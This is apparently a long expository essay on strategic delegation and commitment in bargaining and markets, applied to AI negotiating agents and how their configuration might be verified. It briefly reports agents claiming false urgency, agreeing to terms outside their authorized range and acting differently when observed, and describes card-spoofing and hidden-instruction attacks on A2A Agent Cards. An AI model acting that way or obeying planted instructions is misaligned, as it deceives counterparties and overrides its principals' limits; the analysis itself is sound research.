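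The delay is especially harmful to principals who have exaggerated their agents' patience, because the agent waits as if delay mattered less than it does to the principal. If a principal's true patience is 0.9, a deal reached after 17 rounds is worth about a sixth of what it would have been worth at the start. In Rubinstein's model, the exaggeration did the principal no harm because the agents agreed immediately.

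If each side could see what the other's agent would accept, a soft agent would gain nothing by pretending to be tough, and this reason for delay would disappear. But visible commitments can also cause delay. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models negotiators who openly commit to positions, with commitments that wear off at random times. The result is a war of attrition, in which both sides hold out at first and agreement comes late.

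### Who decides what happens if the talks fail?

Two tough agents can also reach a deal that is bad for both principals. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, describes two nations that bargain over how much each will contribute to a shared benefit, such as lower carbon emissions. Each nation spends the rest of its resources on something only it enjoys, such as health care. Each nation's principal picks a negotiator, and both sides know how much each negotiator cares about the shared benefit. Any agreement is binding.

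Segendorff compares "weak" delegation, in which the principals decide their own nations' contributions if the talks fail, with "strong" delegation, in which the negotiators still decide them. The table gives his results for two identical principals. The second column shows how strongly each negotiator prefers national spending, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Negotiator's preference for national spending | Share contributed by each nation | Each principal's satisfaction |
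|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | none sent | 80% | 1.278 |
| Principals negotiate in person | 0.20 | 90% | 1.340 |
| Weak delegation | 0.28 | 86% | 1.327 |
| Strong delegation | 0.50 | 75% | 1.223 |

Principals choose negotiators tougher than themselves in both cases, but they choose much tougher ones under strong delegation. A negotiator who cares little about emissions, and who will set the nation's contribution if the talks fail, makes failure worse for the other side, which then has to concede more to avoid it. When both nations send such negotiators, they reach an agreement, but each principal would have been better off without negotiating.

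Under weak delegation, neither principal will accept less than they would get if the talks failed, because each could negotiate in person and get at least that much. This suggests that a firm should not let its agent decide what to do after a failed negotiation. Letting an AI purchasing agent cancel existing orders when talks fail is closer to strong delegation.

But each principal gains by handing over authority. In a second essay, Segendorff lets the principals choose how much power to give their negotiators, and in equilibrium they give full power.

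### What people do with visible limits

The theory may overstate how much people demand when they can commit. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of people divided €12, with one making an offer and the other accepting or refusing it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first make an irrevocable commitment to a minimum share, which the proposer saw. A purely selfish responder should have demanded €10, since the proposer could get €2 without a deal. Instead, responders typically asked for about half, or a little more.

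In another version, both sides can commit at the same time. The proposer gains nothing by committing, because she can wait to see the responder's minimum and offer exactly that, while a limit of her own could only conflict with it. Miettinen and Perea, in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, find that the responder's advantage persists over many rounds if both sides can make new commitments before each offer. When both sides have a patience of 0.9, commitment lowers the first proposer's share from 53% to 47%.

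Proposers in the experiment committed themselves anyway, but they too asked for about half. In the later rounds, almost every pair in both versions reached a deal, while refusals remained common in the ordinary game without commitments. Chlaß and Miettinen think the most likely explanations are that people return fair treatment and care about equal opportunity for both sides.

It is not clear how far this would carry over to firms. Everyone in the experiment knew there was €12 to divide, so €6 each was an obvious split. A buyer who doesn't know the seller's costs can't tell what an even split would be, and may unintentionally give its agent a limit that rules out a deal.

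## Why do hidden contracts lose their commitment value?

In most of the examples so far, the other side could read the agent's contract before acting, but real contracts are usually private. A supplier seldom knows how a retailer pays its buyers, and is even less likely to see the prompt behind the retailer's AI agent. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) asked whether an unseen contract can still commit a principal. He found that under some fairly simple conditions it can't, but the exceptions cover a good deal of ordinary business and much of bargaining.

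### The argument step by step

Suppose a rival knows that it faces an agent but can't see the agent's contract.

1. The rival can't react to a contract it doesn't see, so it behaves the same way whatever the contract says.
2. The principal can therefore treat the rival's behaviour as fixed. The best contract makes the agent do whatever serves the principal's true interests against that behaviour.
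3. The rival can work this out. It expects the agent to act as the principal would, and chooses its own best reply.
4. Each side is now making its best reply to the other, judged by the principals' true preferences. That is a Nash equilibrium of the game the principals would have played in person.

By Katz's theorem, a game played through agents with hidden contracts has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as the game without agents. If the original game has only one such outcome, sending an agent with a hidden contract doesn't change it.

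The theorem requires two conditions, and both must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. First, some contract must solve the ordinary agency problem, so that the principal can get the behaviour it wants without giving up anything else. Second, the principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort, so that the agent is, for example, no more averse to risk than the principal. A manager who paid the owner a fixed sum and kept all the profit would then run the firm just as the owner would. Without these conditions, the second step can fail because the owner may have to accept some distortion in the manager's behaviour.

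### A hidden manager in the quantity market

In the earlier quantity example, A's owner visibly hired a manager who acted as if each unit cost $28 instead of the actual $40. In response, B's manager cut output from 20 units to 16, and A's profit rose from $400 to $448.

Now suppose A's owner hires the same manager in secret. B's manager has no reason to cut back and still makes 20 units. A's manager expects this and makes 26. The price falls to $54, leaving a margin of $14 a unit, so A earns $364. The owner would have earned $400 with a manager who acted on the true cost.

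The tough manager is a bad choice whatever B does, as A's profits show:

| B's output | A's manager acts on $40 | A's manager acts on $28 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 units | $484 | $448 |
| 20 units | $400 | $364 |
| 24 units | $324 | $288 |

The tough manager always makes six units too many, which costs A $36. A visible contract was still worth having because it made B cut production from 20 units to 16. That cut was worth $84 to A, leaving A $48 ahead. A hidden contract costs A the same $36 but doesn't make B cut production.

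A's owner can't solve the problem by telling B that the manager is tough. If B believed this and cut its output to 16, A would earn $484 with an ordinary manager and $448 with a tough one. An owner whose claim was believed would therefore earn more by hiring an ordinary manager, so B should ignore the claim unless it can check it.

If both firms have tough managers, each earns $288, but either owner could earn $324 by secretly switching to an ordinary one. The only equilibrium with hidden contracts is the original one, where each firm makes 20 units and earns $400. Secrecy helps the owners here because it avoids the prisoner's dilemma that visible contracts created, but buyers pay a higher price than they would with visible contracts.

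When firms choose prices, secrecy has the opposite effects. A visibly soft manager, who acts as if a $10 unit costs $14.10, helps A's owner by leading B to raise its price. If B can't see the contract and keeps charging $40, the soft manager earns A about $1,792, less than the $1,800 an ordinary manager would earn. Both owners therefore go back to ordinary managers. Each earns $1,800 instead of the $1,874 they could earn with visible contracts, and buyers pay $40 instead of $42.73.

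The evidence on executive pay fits this explanation. The large US firms that Bloomfield studied added revenue targets after a disclosure rule let rivals see such targets. If the targets had worked just as well in secret, the rule would have given the firms no strategic reason to add them.

### Terms that commit as a side effect

Katz thought his conditions would typically not hold. A manager with one job usually minds risk more than shareholders who own many companies, and most people need an incentive to work hard. Owners write contract terms to address both problems, and Katz showed that these terms can credibly commit the agent even though outsiders never see them.

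Suppose A's costs swing from year to year for reasons the manager can't control. A manager paid only on profit would want compensation for the risk, so the owner bases part of the pay on sales. B's manager hasn't seen the contract but knows the industry, and can guess that A's manager has a sales bonus and will overproduce. If the bonus makes A's manager act as if the cost were $28, B does best to cut output to 16 units, just as it would if its manager had read the contract.

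B can rely on its guess because A's owner doesn't want to remove the bonus secretly. But this also means the owner can't choose how much commitment to have. The size of the bonus depends on the risk, and the side effect may be harmful. In the price example, a sales bonus would lower A's profit.

### A hidden agent in bargaining

Katz's theorem allows delegation to matter more when a game has several Nash equilibria, because some of them may depend on threats that a principal would not carry out in person but an agent with a hidden contract might.

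In Koçkesen and Ok's small bargaining game, the high offer ($5 for the responder instead of $1) depends on a threat of this kind.

Koçkesen and Ok then let the responder hire an agent whose contract the proposer can't see. He knows only whether he faces her or an agent. With the same $1 fee and 50-cent arranging cost as before, hiring leaves the responder with these amounts:

| | Proposer offers low | Proposer offers high |
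|---|---|---|
| **Tough contract (agent refuses low offers)** | −$1.50 | $3.50 |
| **Weak contract (agent accepts any offer)** | −$0.50 | $3.50 |

If she plays in person, she gets $1.

A proposer who meets an agent has to guess which contract it has. A high offer brings him $1 either way. A low offer brings him $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, so he offers low if he thinks the chance of a weak contract is above one in five.

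The game therefore has equilibria with and without an agent. In those without one, the responder accepts a low offer and gets $1. She doesn't hire an agent because the proposer would suspect a weak contract and make a low offer at least 62.5% of the time, which is enough to make hiring unprofitable. In the equilibria with an agent, the contract is tough with at least 80% probability, the proposer makes a high offer, and the responder keeps $3.50.

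Hidden toughness can survive in this game because it doesn't lower the principal's payoff. A tough bargaining agent only has to refuse low offers, and nobody makes one in this equilibrium, whereas a tough manager in the quantity market has to actually overproduce. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain that, in general, a hidden contract can make an agent act against the principal's interests only at points that the game never reaches in equilibrium. At any point the game does reach, the principal and agent could share a larger total by writing a different contract.

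The tough contract seems to require the responder to know which offer her agent received, since she pays the agent for refusing a low one and accepting a high one. That may be unrealistic, since a seller, for instance, might know whether an agent sold an item but not at what price. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, avoid this requirement with a contract that depends only on the agent's reply. In this game, the agent could keep whatever it wins from the proposer but owe the responder $4 if it accepts an offer and $1 if it refuses. The agent would then lose $1 by refusing any offer, lose $3 by accepting a low one and gain $1 by accepting a high one, so it would refuse low offers and accept high ones. The responder receives $4, pays the 50-cent arranging cost and again keeps $3.50.

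### Would anyone pay for an agent who changes nothing?

In the theory so far, a hidden agent can work but won't necessarily do so. Koçkesen and Ok think it should. If the responder hires an agent on a weak contract and the proposer offers low, she loses 50 cents, when she could have had $1 by staying in the game herself. A proposer who meets an agent should therefore infer that she paid for it because she expects a high offer, which only a tough contract gives him reason to make. Game theorists call this forward induction, which means treating a player's earlier choice as evidence about the player's strategy.

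Koçkesen and Ok extend the argument to finite games in which two players take turns and see each other's moves. They assume that the principal would do better in some other Nash equilibrium than by playing in person, and that this equilibrium doesn't depend on an empty threat by the other side. They also assume that agents are cheap enough, and that the other side treats an unexpected agent as part of some equilibrium in which the principal hires one. Under these conditions, the principal always hires an agent and gains from it.

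They apply this to markets where one firm chooses its output before the other. If A moved first in the quantity example, it would make 30 units and B would make 15, for profits of $450 and $225. But B's owner could hire a manager who earns a fee only for making exactly 20 units, whatever A does. If A expects this, its best choice is also to make 20, and B earns $400 before hiring costs. A doesn't have to see the contract, as long as it believes that B wouldn't have hired a manager just to make 15.

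The payoffs in the bargaining game suggest an objection. Once the responder has decided to hire an agent, a weak contract is never worse for her than a tough one, and it saves her $1 if the proposer offers low. A cautious responder would therefore choose the weak contract, a proposer who realised this would offer low, and hiring would no longer pay. Koçkesen and Ok concede that this reasoning rules out equilibria with an agent, but they show that such equilibria remain if there is some chance, however small, that the proposer will see the contract.

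A proposer who didn't expect an agent might also conclude that the responder made a mistake. Koçkesen and Ok consider this unlikely because hiring takes time and money, and people usually think before doing it. But people also hire agents because they are busy or bad at bargaining. A proposer who meets one of these agents has much less reason to assume it is tough.

An experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, suggests that people don't make the inference. In their ultimatum game, responders who used an agent with an unobserved contract got a smaller share, because proposers thought the agent would be more willing to accept low offers. Koçkesen and Ok reply that the experiment offered different contracts from their model and didn't let the delegating player choose to play in person, so the presence of an agent revealed less. That is a fair objection to treating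 the experiment as a test of their theory. But many real principals, such as large companies, can hardly negotiate in person either, and the experiment may be the better guide for them.

The other side must at least know that there is an agent, which may be hard to establish. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) describes an experiment in which a proposer could either hand the decision to a third party or make it themselves and claim to have handed it over. The responder couldn't tell the difference, and a significant number of proposers made the false claim ("false delegation").

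Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, had also found that hidden delegation can help players who are free to play for themselves. They concluded that the benefit depends on whether the parties can meet repeatedly, how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement, and the type of delegation. In "incentive" delegation, the principal gives the agent a pay scheme and lets it choose its actions. In "instructive" delegation, the principal tells the agent exactly what to do in each situation.

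When both sides can use hidden contracts, the theory predicts even less. In *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007), Koçkesen found, for games with sequential moves, that such contracts can support any Nash equilibrium outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves. In the bargaining game, that includes the high offer. The result doesn't cover the low offer, which gives the responder only the $1 she can guarantee herself, but that offer remains an equilibrium outcome because it is what happens when both sides play in person. Which offer occurs would depend on what proposers generally believe about agents, and either belief could sustain itself.

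### Which assumptions fail for AI agents?

AI agents seem at first to fit Katz's conditions better than managers do. They have no income to worry about and don't need a bonus to work hard, so their principals have no reason to write the pay terms that commit a manager by accident. If a prompt could make an AI agent act exactly as its principal would, a hidden prompt would have no commitment value in the quantity market.

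But a prompt can't do this reliably. In Liu's simulations, consumers' agents often breached their duties. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) distinguishes six kinds of misaligned behaviour in negotiating agents, such as claiming urgency without basis and agreeing to terms outside their authorized range. The ordinary agency problem remains, although its causes are different.

A principal can respond by restricting the agent, which may work like the manager's sales bonus. Suppose a firm worries that sellers will talk its purchasing agent into overpaying, so it sets a spending cap of $16,000. A seller who knows that firms commonly do this has some reason to believe in a cap it can't see, because the firm wants the cap for its own protection and wouldn't secretly remove it. The seller still has to guess the amount, and if it guesses too high, it may hold out for a price the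 agent can't pay.

Koçkesen and Ok's argument is probably weaker for AI agents, because it depends on the principal deliberately paying to hire an agent. A firm might use an AI agent just to save an employee's time, and leave its settings unchanged. In the bargaining game, the proposer makes a high offer only if he thinks at least four in five agents are tough. If a quarter of them accept anything, a low offer earns him $1.25 on average and a high one earns him $1, so he makes everyone the low offer, including the tough agents.

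Some AI agents are expensive. *AI Mediators* (2025) models the choice of agents as a design game in which a player's costs can include training and running the agent. If a firm visibly paid to train its own negotiator, a rival could reasonably wonder why it hadn't used the standard model. But the firm might only have wanted fewer mistakes, so the expense would be weaker evidence of toughness than in Koçkesen and Ok's game.

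Katz also assumes that the principal can choose how the agent behaves. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) notes that standard theories of delegation similarly assume that an organisation ultimately sets its own decision boundaries and can revise them. A firm that uses another company's model controls only some of those boundaries. If the developer has trained the model to bargain in a certain way and the firm can't change this, a rival that knows the model can predict how the model will bargain without reading the firm's prompt, so the firm is committed without having intended to be.

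*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) suggests what such habits look like. It tested several older OpenAI models on a sale in which the seller could accept no less than $225,000. Without information about the context, buyers running on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini repeatedly opened at exactly that price. GPT-4.1-mini also timed its largest concession similarly whether the buyer's position was strong or weak, so a seller who knew this could plan around it.

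An accidental commitment of this kind may well be a commitment to act softly. A model that gives way too easily would hurt a firm in bargaining, but could help two firms that compete on price. In either case, the habit commits the firm only if a private prompt can't override it. In the price example, if both firms used soft agents, either could earn about $1,883 instead of $1,874 by secretly making its own agent act on the true cost. The gain is small, but a rival that knew the change was easy to make would expect the firm to make it.

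Sending an agent can also commit a principal against its own later impulses, even if the other side sees nothing. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people delegated to agents they set up in advance. Participants couldn't change course during the game, so they had less chance to react emotionally to what others did. In one experiment, people behaved more fairly in bargaining games when they acted through a programmed agent. Katz's theorem doesn't cover this benefit because it assumes principals who would act in their own best interests if they played in person.

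Finally, both Katz's argument and the case for hidden agents assume that each side predicts what the other will do and makes its best reply. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that language-model agents often don't. Agents told about the other side's preferences represented them accurately and early in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better deals. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers, and much less on what each side valued. Against such an opponent, a hidden instruction to open with an extreme offer might get the principal a better deal even though it doesn't commit the principal to anything.

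## How visible and how permanent must an agent's preferences be?

Most agents work under terms that fall between the published contracts of the early models and the hidden ones that Katz studied. A rival may have a leaked copy of a manager's bonus plan that is probably genuine, a prompt that the owner could rewrite tomorrow, or only a record of how the agent behaved in its last ten deals. The effects of delegation differ greatly across these cases, and in one of them a tiny flaw seems to destroy the whole advantage.

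### A signal that is almost always right

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if the other side sees a commitment slightly imperfectly. In his example, a leader moves first and a follower moves second. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs and computes every equilibrium. In the table, the leader can be tough or ordinary, the follower can retreat or hold its ground, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

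| | Follower retreats | Follower holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader is tough** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader is ordinary** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Being tough lowers the leader's payoff by 1 whatever the follower does, and a retreat by the follower raises it by 2. If the two choose at the same time, the leader is ordinary, the follower holds, and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice before choosing, the leader does better to be tough, because the follower then gets 2 by retreating and only 1 by holding. The follower retreats, and the leader gets 5.

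Now suppose the follower sees a signal of the leader's choice that is right 99% of the time. A follower who is sure that the leader is tough will treat an "ordinary" signal as an error and retreat anyway. But if the follower retreats whatever it sees, the leader can be ordinary and get 6. So there is no equilibrium in which the leader is certain to be tough. The only equilibrium in pure strategies, where nobody randomises, is the one where each player gets 4.

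Bagwell concluded that the first mover loses its advantage if the follower observes its choice with even slight noise. The argument is the same as Katz's. A follower who is already certain of the leader's choice has no reason to use the signal, so the leader is in the same position as if the choice were hidden.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this result depends on ruling out randomised choices. Suppose the leader is tough 99% of the time and ordinary 1% of the time. When the follower sees "ordinary", the signal is as likely to be wrong as right, so the follower is willing either to retreat or not. In equilibrium, it retreats 49% of the time after seeing "ordinary" and always after seeing "tough". The leader then expects a payoff of 4.99 whether it is tough or ordinary, so it is willing to randomise too.

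Using the formulas in Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, we can see how the leader does as the signal gets worse:

| Signal is right | Leader is tough | Follower retreats after seeing "ordinary" | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% of the time | 49% of the time | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% of the time | 37.5% of the time | 4.88 |
| 75% | up to 75% of the time | never | 4.50 |

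If the signal is any worse than 75%, this equilibrium disappears and the leader gets 4. Above 75%, the leader loses very little.

The reply's weakness is that Bagwell's equilibrium still exists alongside this one. With a 99% signal, a third exists in which the leader is tough only 1% of the time and gets about 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens used a theory of how rational players choose among equilibria, and found that players would choose the one where the leader is nearly always tough. For games with more players, *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that small noise generally leaves at least one of the outcomes possible under perfect observation roughly intact, but not necessarily all.

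Bagwell's result also requires the follower to be certain of what the leader intends to do and that the leader will do it. Suppose leaders make the wrong choice by mistake 5% of the time. A follower who expects toughness but sees "ordinary" should then think there is an 84% chance that the leader really is ordinary, because mistakes are more common than wrong signals. The follower therefore doesn't back down, so the leader gets 4.98 by being tough and 4.02 by being ordinary. A little doubt about the leader gives the follower a reason to act on the signal, and neither player has to randomise.

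### What people do with a noisy signal

Huck and Müller tested the argument on 120 economics students in Berlin, using payoffs similar to Bagwell's. Each version had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. Participants drew numbered chips from an urn to produce the noise. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders chose to be tough.

| Wrong signals | Round 1 | Round 5 |
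|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 |

With 1% noise, almost every leader was tough by the end, and 18 of the 19 followers who saw a "tough" signal in the last round retreated. With 10% noise, most leaders at first gave up on commitment, as Bagwell's argument suggests, but half of them were tough by round five. The published version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability* covers four levels of signal quality and also finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

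Oddly, leaders played tough less often when the signal was perfect than when it had a 1% error rate. Huck and Müller think the students in the perfect-signal group understood the game after two rounds, got bored, and started trying other things.

These students were given a signal, but in business somebody has to read the contract, and this may matter more than noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, including competition in quantities and in prices, even a small cost of observing the leader eliminates the value of commitment. In the quantity market, A has a single best output for any given chance that B is watching, so A has no reason to randomise. B can therefore work out that output without paying to look. Once B stops looking, A goes back to 20 units.

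This result assumes that players reason very carefully, and the same work finds that commitment regains its value if they sometimes make mistakes. The result may also depend on the kind of game. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies contests in which the second mover can choose how precise a signal to buy, and finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

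### Contracts that the principal can rewrite

Even a clear signal doesn't help if it describes a contract that is no longer in force. In 1995, Bernard Caillaud, Bruno Jullien and Pierre Picard modelled competing principals who can publish their agents' contracts and then secretly replace them. They found that a published contract doesn't commit the principal if principal and agent have the same information, but it can still have some effect if the agent has private information.

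The first half holds because the owner could gain by secretly revising the contract. If A's owner published a tough contract in the quantity market and B believed it, the owner could earn $36 more by secretly restoring the manager's ordinary incentives. The owner could share that gain with the manager, so both would agree to the change. B expects this and keeps making 20 units, so publishing the contract has no more effect than hiding it.

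Private information can prevent the revision because the principal no longer knows what terms the agent would accept. If they can't agree on a new contract, the published one stays in force, so its terms still matter.

The small bargaining game from the first section illustrates this. The responder has hired a tough agent, who earns a $1 fee for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. The proposer makes a low offer anyway. If the agent accepts it, the responder gets $1. Suppose that completing a deal also takes the agent some work. For 85% of agents, doing this work is as bad as losing 90 cents, and the other 15% don't mind it.

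If the responder knows which kind of agent she has, she can always buy its consent for the $1 fee plus either 90 cents or almost nothing. This leaves her at least 10 cents better off than a refusal would. The proposer knows this, so he makes a low offer.

If only the agent knows, she has to choose between two ways of buying it off:

- She can add 90 cents to the fee, which every agent will accept, and gain 10 cents.
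- She can add a token amount, which only 15% of agents will accept, and gain about 15 cents on average.

She adds the token amount, and 85% of agents still refuse. A low offer is now worth only 75 cents to the proposer, while a high offer is worth $1, so he makes the high offer even though he knows she can rewrite the contract.

Private information protects the contract here because the responder would rather let most deals fail than overpay the agent. But the tough contract survives only if between 10% and 20% of agents find the work easy. If only 5% did, she would do better to pay every agent the 90 cents, and every low offer would succeed. If 30% did, the proposer would earn $1.50 on average from a low offer, so he would risk making one. How much commitment the principal gets therefore depends on the agency problem, as it does when a sales bonus commits a manager by accident.

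AI agents probably don't get this protection. A human agent can refuse a new contract or demand more money for it, but a firm can change its AI agent's prompt without asking the agent, which has no fee to renegotiate. So in the respect Caillaud, Jullien and Picard thought important, an AI agent is closer to the case where a published contract doesn't commit the principal, unless someone else controls the changes.

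### Preferences that others see only some of the time

So far, a principal has chosen the agent's preferences deliberately. Preferences could also spread by imitation, if firms copy whatever kind of agent has earned the most. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied such a process in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). Players meet in random pairs and act on their own preferences, which may differ from the actual payoffs. Preferences that bring higher actual payoffs become more common. Depending on the version of the model, players see their opponents' preferences always, never, or with some probability in between.

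If players always see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing, if everyone adopted it, would give them a higher payoff. If they never see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the actual payoffs. The second result is an evolutionary counterpart of Katz's theorem, since hidden preferences again make no difference.

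In the quantity market, visible toughness left both owners poorer. The first result differs because those owners could choose only how much weight to put on revenue, while Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya allow every possible preference. Some preferences lead a manager to produce little when facing another with the same preferences and a lot when facing anyone else. With such managers, the two firms could each make 15 units and earn $450, more than the $400 they earn with ordinary managers. This outcome is efficient only for the firms, since buyers would pay $70 a unit instead of $60.

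For outcomes in which nobody randomises, both results also hold approximately when preferences are almost always or almost never visible. An important exception is that even a very small chance of preferences being seen can make an inefficient equilibrium unstable.

Suppose each player can help the other at a cost of $1, and the help is worth $3. At first, nobody helps. Then a few newcomers arrive. They are indifferent between helping and not helping, and they help only when they recognise one another. If they recognise each other 10% of the time, a newcomer who meets another newcomer pays 10 cents on average and receives 30 cents. Newcomers do as well as anybody else when they meet the original players, so they earn more overall and spread.

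Visibility of 10% would be useless to Bagwell's leader, who needs a signal that is right at least 75% of the time. The newcomers need much less because they take no risk when they recognise nobody. They help only after they have seen something, whereas a tough leader pays for being tough whether or not the follower notices. (Whether partly visible AI agents could sustain cooperation in this way is a question for a later section.)

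### Preferences that the other side learns from play

A rival that can't see an agent's contract may still adapt to what the agent does. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2022), the computer scientists Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan examined people who use learning agents to play the same game many times, as advertisers do in online auctions. Each user tells their agent what the outcomes are worth, and the agent adjusts its play so that in the long run it does about as well as the best fixed choice would have. Kolumbus and Nisan found that users generally have an incentive to misreport these values to their own agents.

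In the quantity market, this can work with a very simple learner. Suppose each firm's software chooses the output that would have been best against the other firm's last output. Both firms start at 20 units. A's owner then secretly tells A's software that a unit costs $28.

| Round | A makes | B makes | A's true profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20 | 20 | $400 |
| 1 | 26 | 20 | $364 |
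| 2 | 26 | 17 | $442 |
| 3 | 27.5 | 17 | $426 |
| 4 | 27.5 | 16.25 | $447 |
| Eventually | 28 | 16 | $448 |

In the first round, A loses $36, the same as with a hidden tough manager. B's software then reacts to the extra output, and after two rounds A is ahead. In the end, both firms produce what they would have produced if B had read the false cost in A's instructions.

Repeated play also makes secret revision less attractive. If A's owner restores the true cost once B is making 16 units, A earns $484 in the next round. B's software then starts to increase output, and A's profit falls to $418, then $420, then $405, on its way back to $400. By the third round, the owner has lost more than they gained from the revision.

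This kind of commitment has limits. B's owner can use the same trick, and if both owners tell their software that a unit costs $28, each ends up with $288, as in the managers' prisoner's dilemma. The method also requires B to adjust while the game is still going on, so it doesn't help a firm negotiating once with a stranger. What an owner should report also depends on the rules of the game. In related work on auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users of such software should report their true valuations when the winner pays its own bid, but can gain from misreporting when the winner pays the second-highest bid. This is the reverse of the usual advice for people who bid for themselves.

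### What people read into a delegate

The mere presence of an agent may also lead people to conclusions that the principal doesn't want. In some treatments of Fershtman and Gneezy's ultimatum experiment, the proposer sent a delegate to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In others, the responder sent a delegate to answer the offer, under a contract that the proposer couldn't see.

The proposer has no strategic need for a delegate in this game, because the offer is already a commitment. Yet proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, whether delegation was required or optional. They openly paid their delegates to make unequal offers, so responders had little reason to think the proposer was innocent. One possible explanation is that people are less willing to punish a greedy offer if that means refusing someone who is only doing a job.

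As we saw, responders did worse with a delegate whose contract was hidden, because proposers expected the delegate to be soft. Under Katz's theorem, people would treat such a delegate as a copy of the principal. Instead they guessed how it would behave, which helped proposers and hurt responders. A firm that tells a supplier only that an AI agent will handle the talks likewise risks having the supplier expect a soft negotiator.

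### How accurate, how early and how hard to undo?

The accuracy that a disclosure needs depends on what toughness costs and what it gains. In the quantity market, a tough manager costs A $36, and B's cut from 20 units to 16 is worth $84 to A. If B simply believed whatever it saw, and the disclosure were right with probability p, being tough would improve A's position by:

84 × (2p − 1) − 36

This is positive if p is above about 71%. By the same reasoning, the threshold in Bagwell's game is 75%, because toughness lowers the leader's payoff by half as much as a retreat raises it.

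An inspection can commit the leader even if it misses many fakes, as long as it never fails a genuine agent. Suppose a tough leader always passes, but an ordinary one sometimes passes too. A failed inspection then proves that the leader is ordinary, so the follower cannot dismiss it as a mistake, and Bagwell's problem disappears. In his game, the leader gets 5 by being tough, and an ordinary leader who passes half the time also gets 5 on average, so the inspection has to catch only half of the ordinary leaders.

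But these calculations assume that errors are accidental. If an ordinary leader can arrange to pass every time, the inspection is useless, however rare its accidental errors are. The inspection therefore has to be accurate against a principal who is trying to cheat.

Disclosing only part of what binds an agent can be enough. If A could visibly bind itself to make at least 30 units, B would make 15 and A would earn $450, without showing B anything else. *The Limits of Commitment*, by Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, studies leaders who can commit only to a set of options. If the available sets are successive ranges, the leader does no worse than in simultaneous play and no better than with full commitment. With other sets, it can end up worse off than if it couldn't commit at all. A firm that discloses only some of its agent's limits should therefore check what the other side will expect the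 agent to do within them.

A must also disclose the contract before B decides. If B has already settled on 20 units when it learns about A's tough manager, A is no better off than if the contract had stayed hidden. Even a little effort or expense in checking the contract can remove the value of commitment, so A should make checking as easy as possible.

Finally, the contract has to stay in force until the agent has acted. A penalty can ensure this if it exceeds what the principal would gain from a secret revision, which is $36 in the quantity market and $1 in the bargaining game. In the bargaining game, the principal is tempted to revise the contract only after receiving a low offer, so a commitment that expires when the offer is made would be useless.

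A revision that is possible but not certain affects the two cases differently. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A's owner will manage to restore the manager's ordinary incentives. B then cuts output to 18 units instead of 16, and A earns about $423 on average, so A gets roughly half the gain it would get if a revision were impossible. In the bargaining game, the responder gets either the full benefit of her tough agent or none of it, because the proposer switches to a low offer once he thinks the chance of a revision to a weak contract is above one in five. He offers high if he puts that chance at 19% and low if he puts it at 21%.

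## Can the other side verify how an AI agent is configured?

Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent tells a supplier that it may not pay more than $16,000. For this to work as a commitment, the supplier has to be able to verify the limit and trust that it will stay in force. The supplier would have to know:

- which model is running, including any extra training the retailer has given it
- the full text of the agent's instructions, including any that the supplier can't normally see
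- which tools the agent can use and what limits they enforce, such as the most its payment software will release
- whether anyone at the retailer can overrule the agent
- whether the agent that the supplier inspected is the one that will bargain

None of the methods below establishes all of this. Researchers developed many of them for customers who suspect an AI provider of quietly serving a cheaper model than the one they paid for. The supplier instead distrusts the retailer, which is usually the provider's customer, and this changes which methods are useful.

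### Agent Cards

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for communication between AI agents from different companies. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires each agent that offers services to others to have an Agent Card, a small file with its name, description, version, network addresses, skills and security requirements. The card has no field for the model, the instructions, spending limits or a human's power to overrule the agent. This is deliberate, because one of the protocol's principles is "opaque execution", meaning that agents can work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a shorter card, with only a name, description, addresses, version and skills.

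The retailer could add its $16,000 limit to the card as an extension, but the supplier would have only the retailer's word for it. As with the owner's claim to have hired a tough manager, the supplier should ignore this claim unless it can check it.

A signature on the card doesn't solve this. Signing is optional, and *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that a signature shows nobody has altered the card, but the reader still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Ghumare also describes two attacks that use the cards. An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, or hide instructions in the description, hoping that the agent reading it will follow them.

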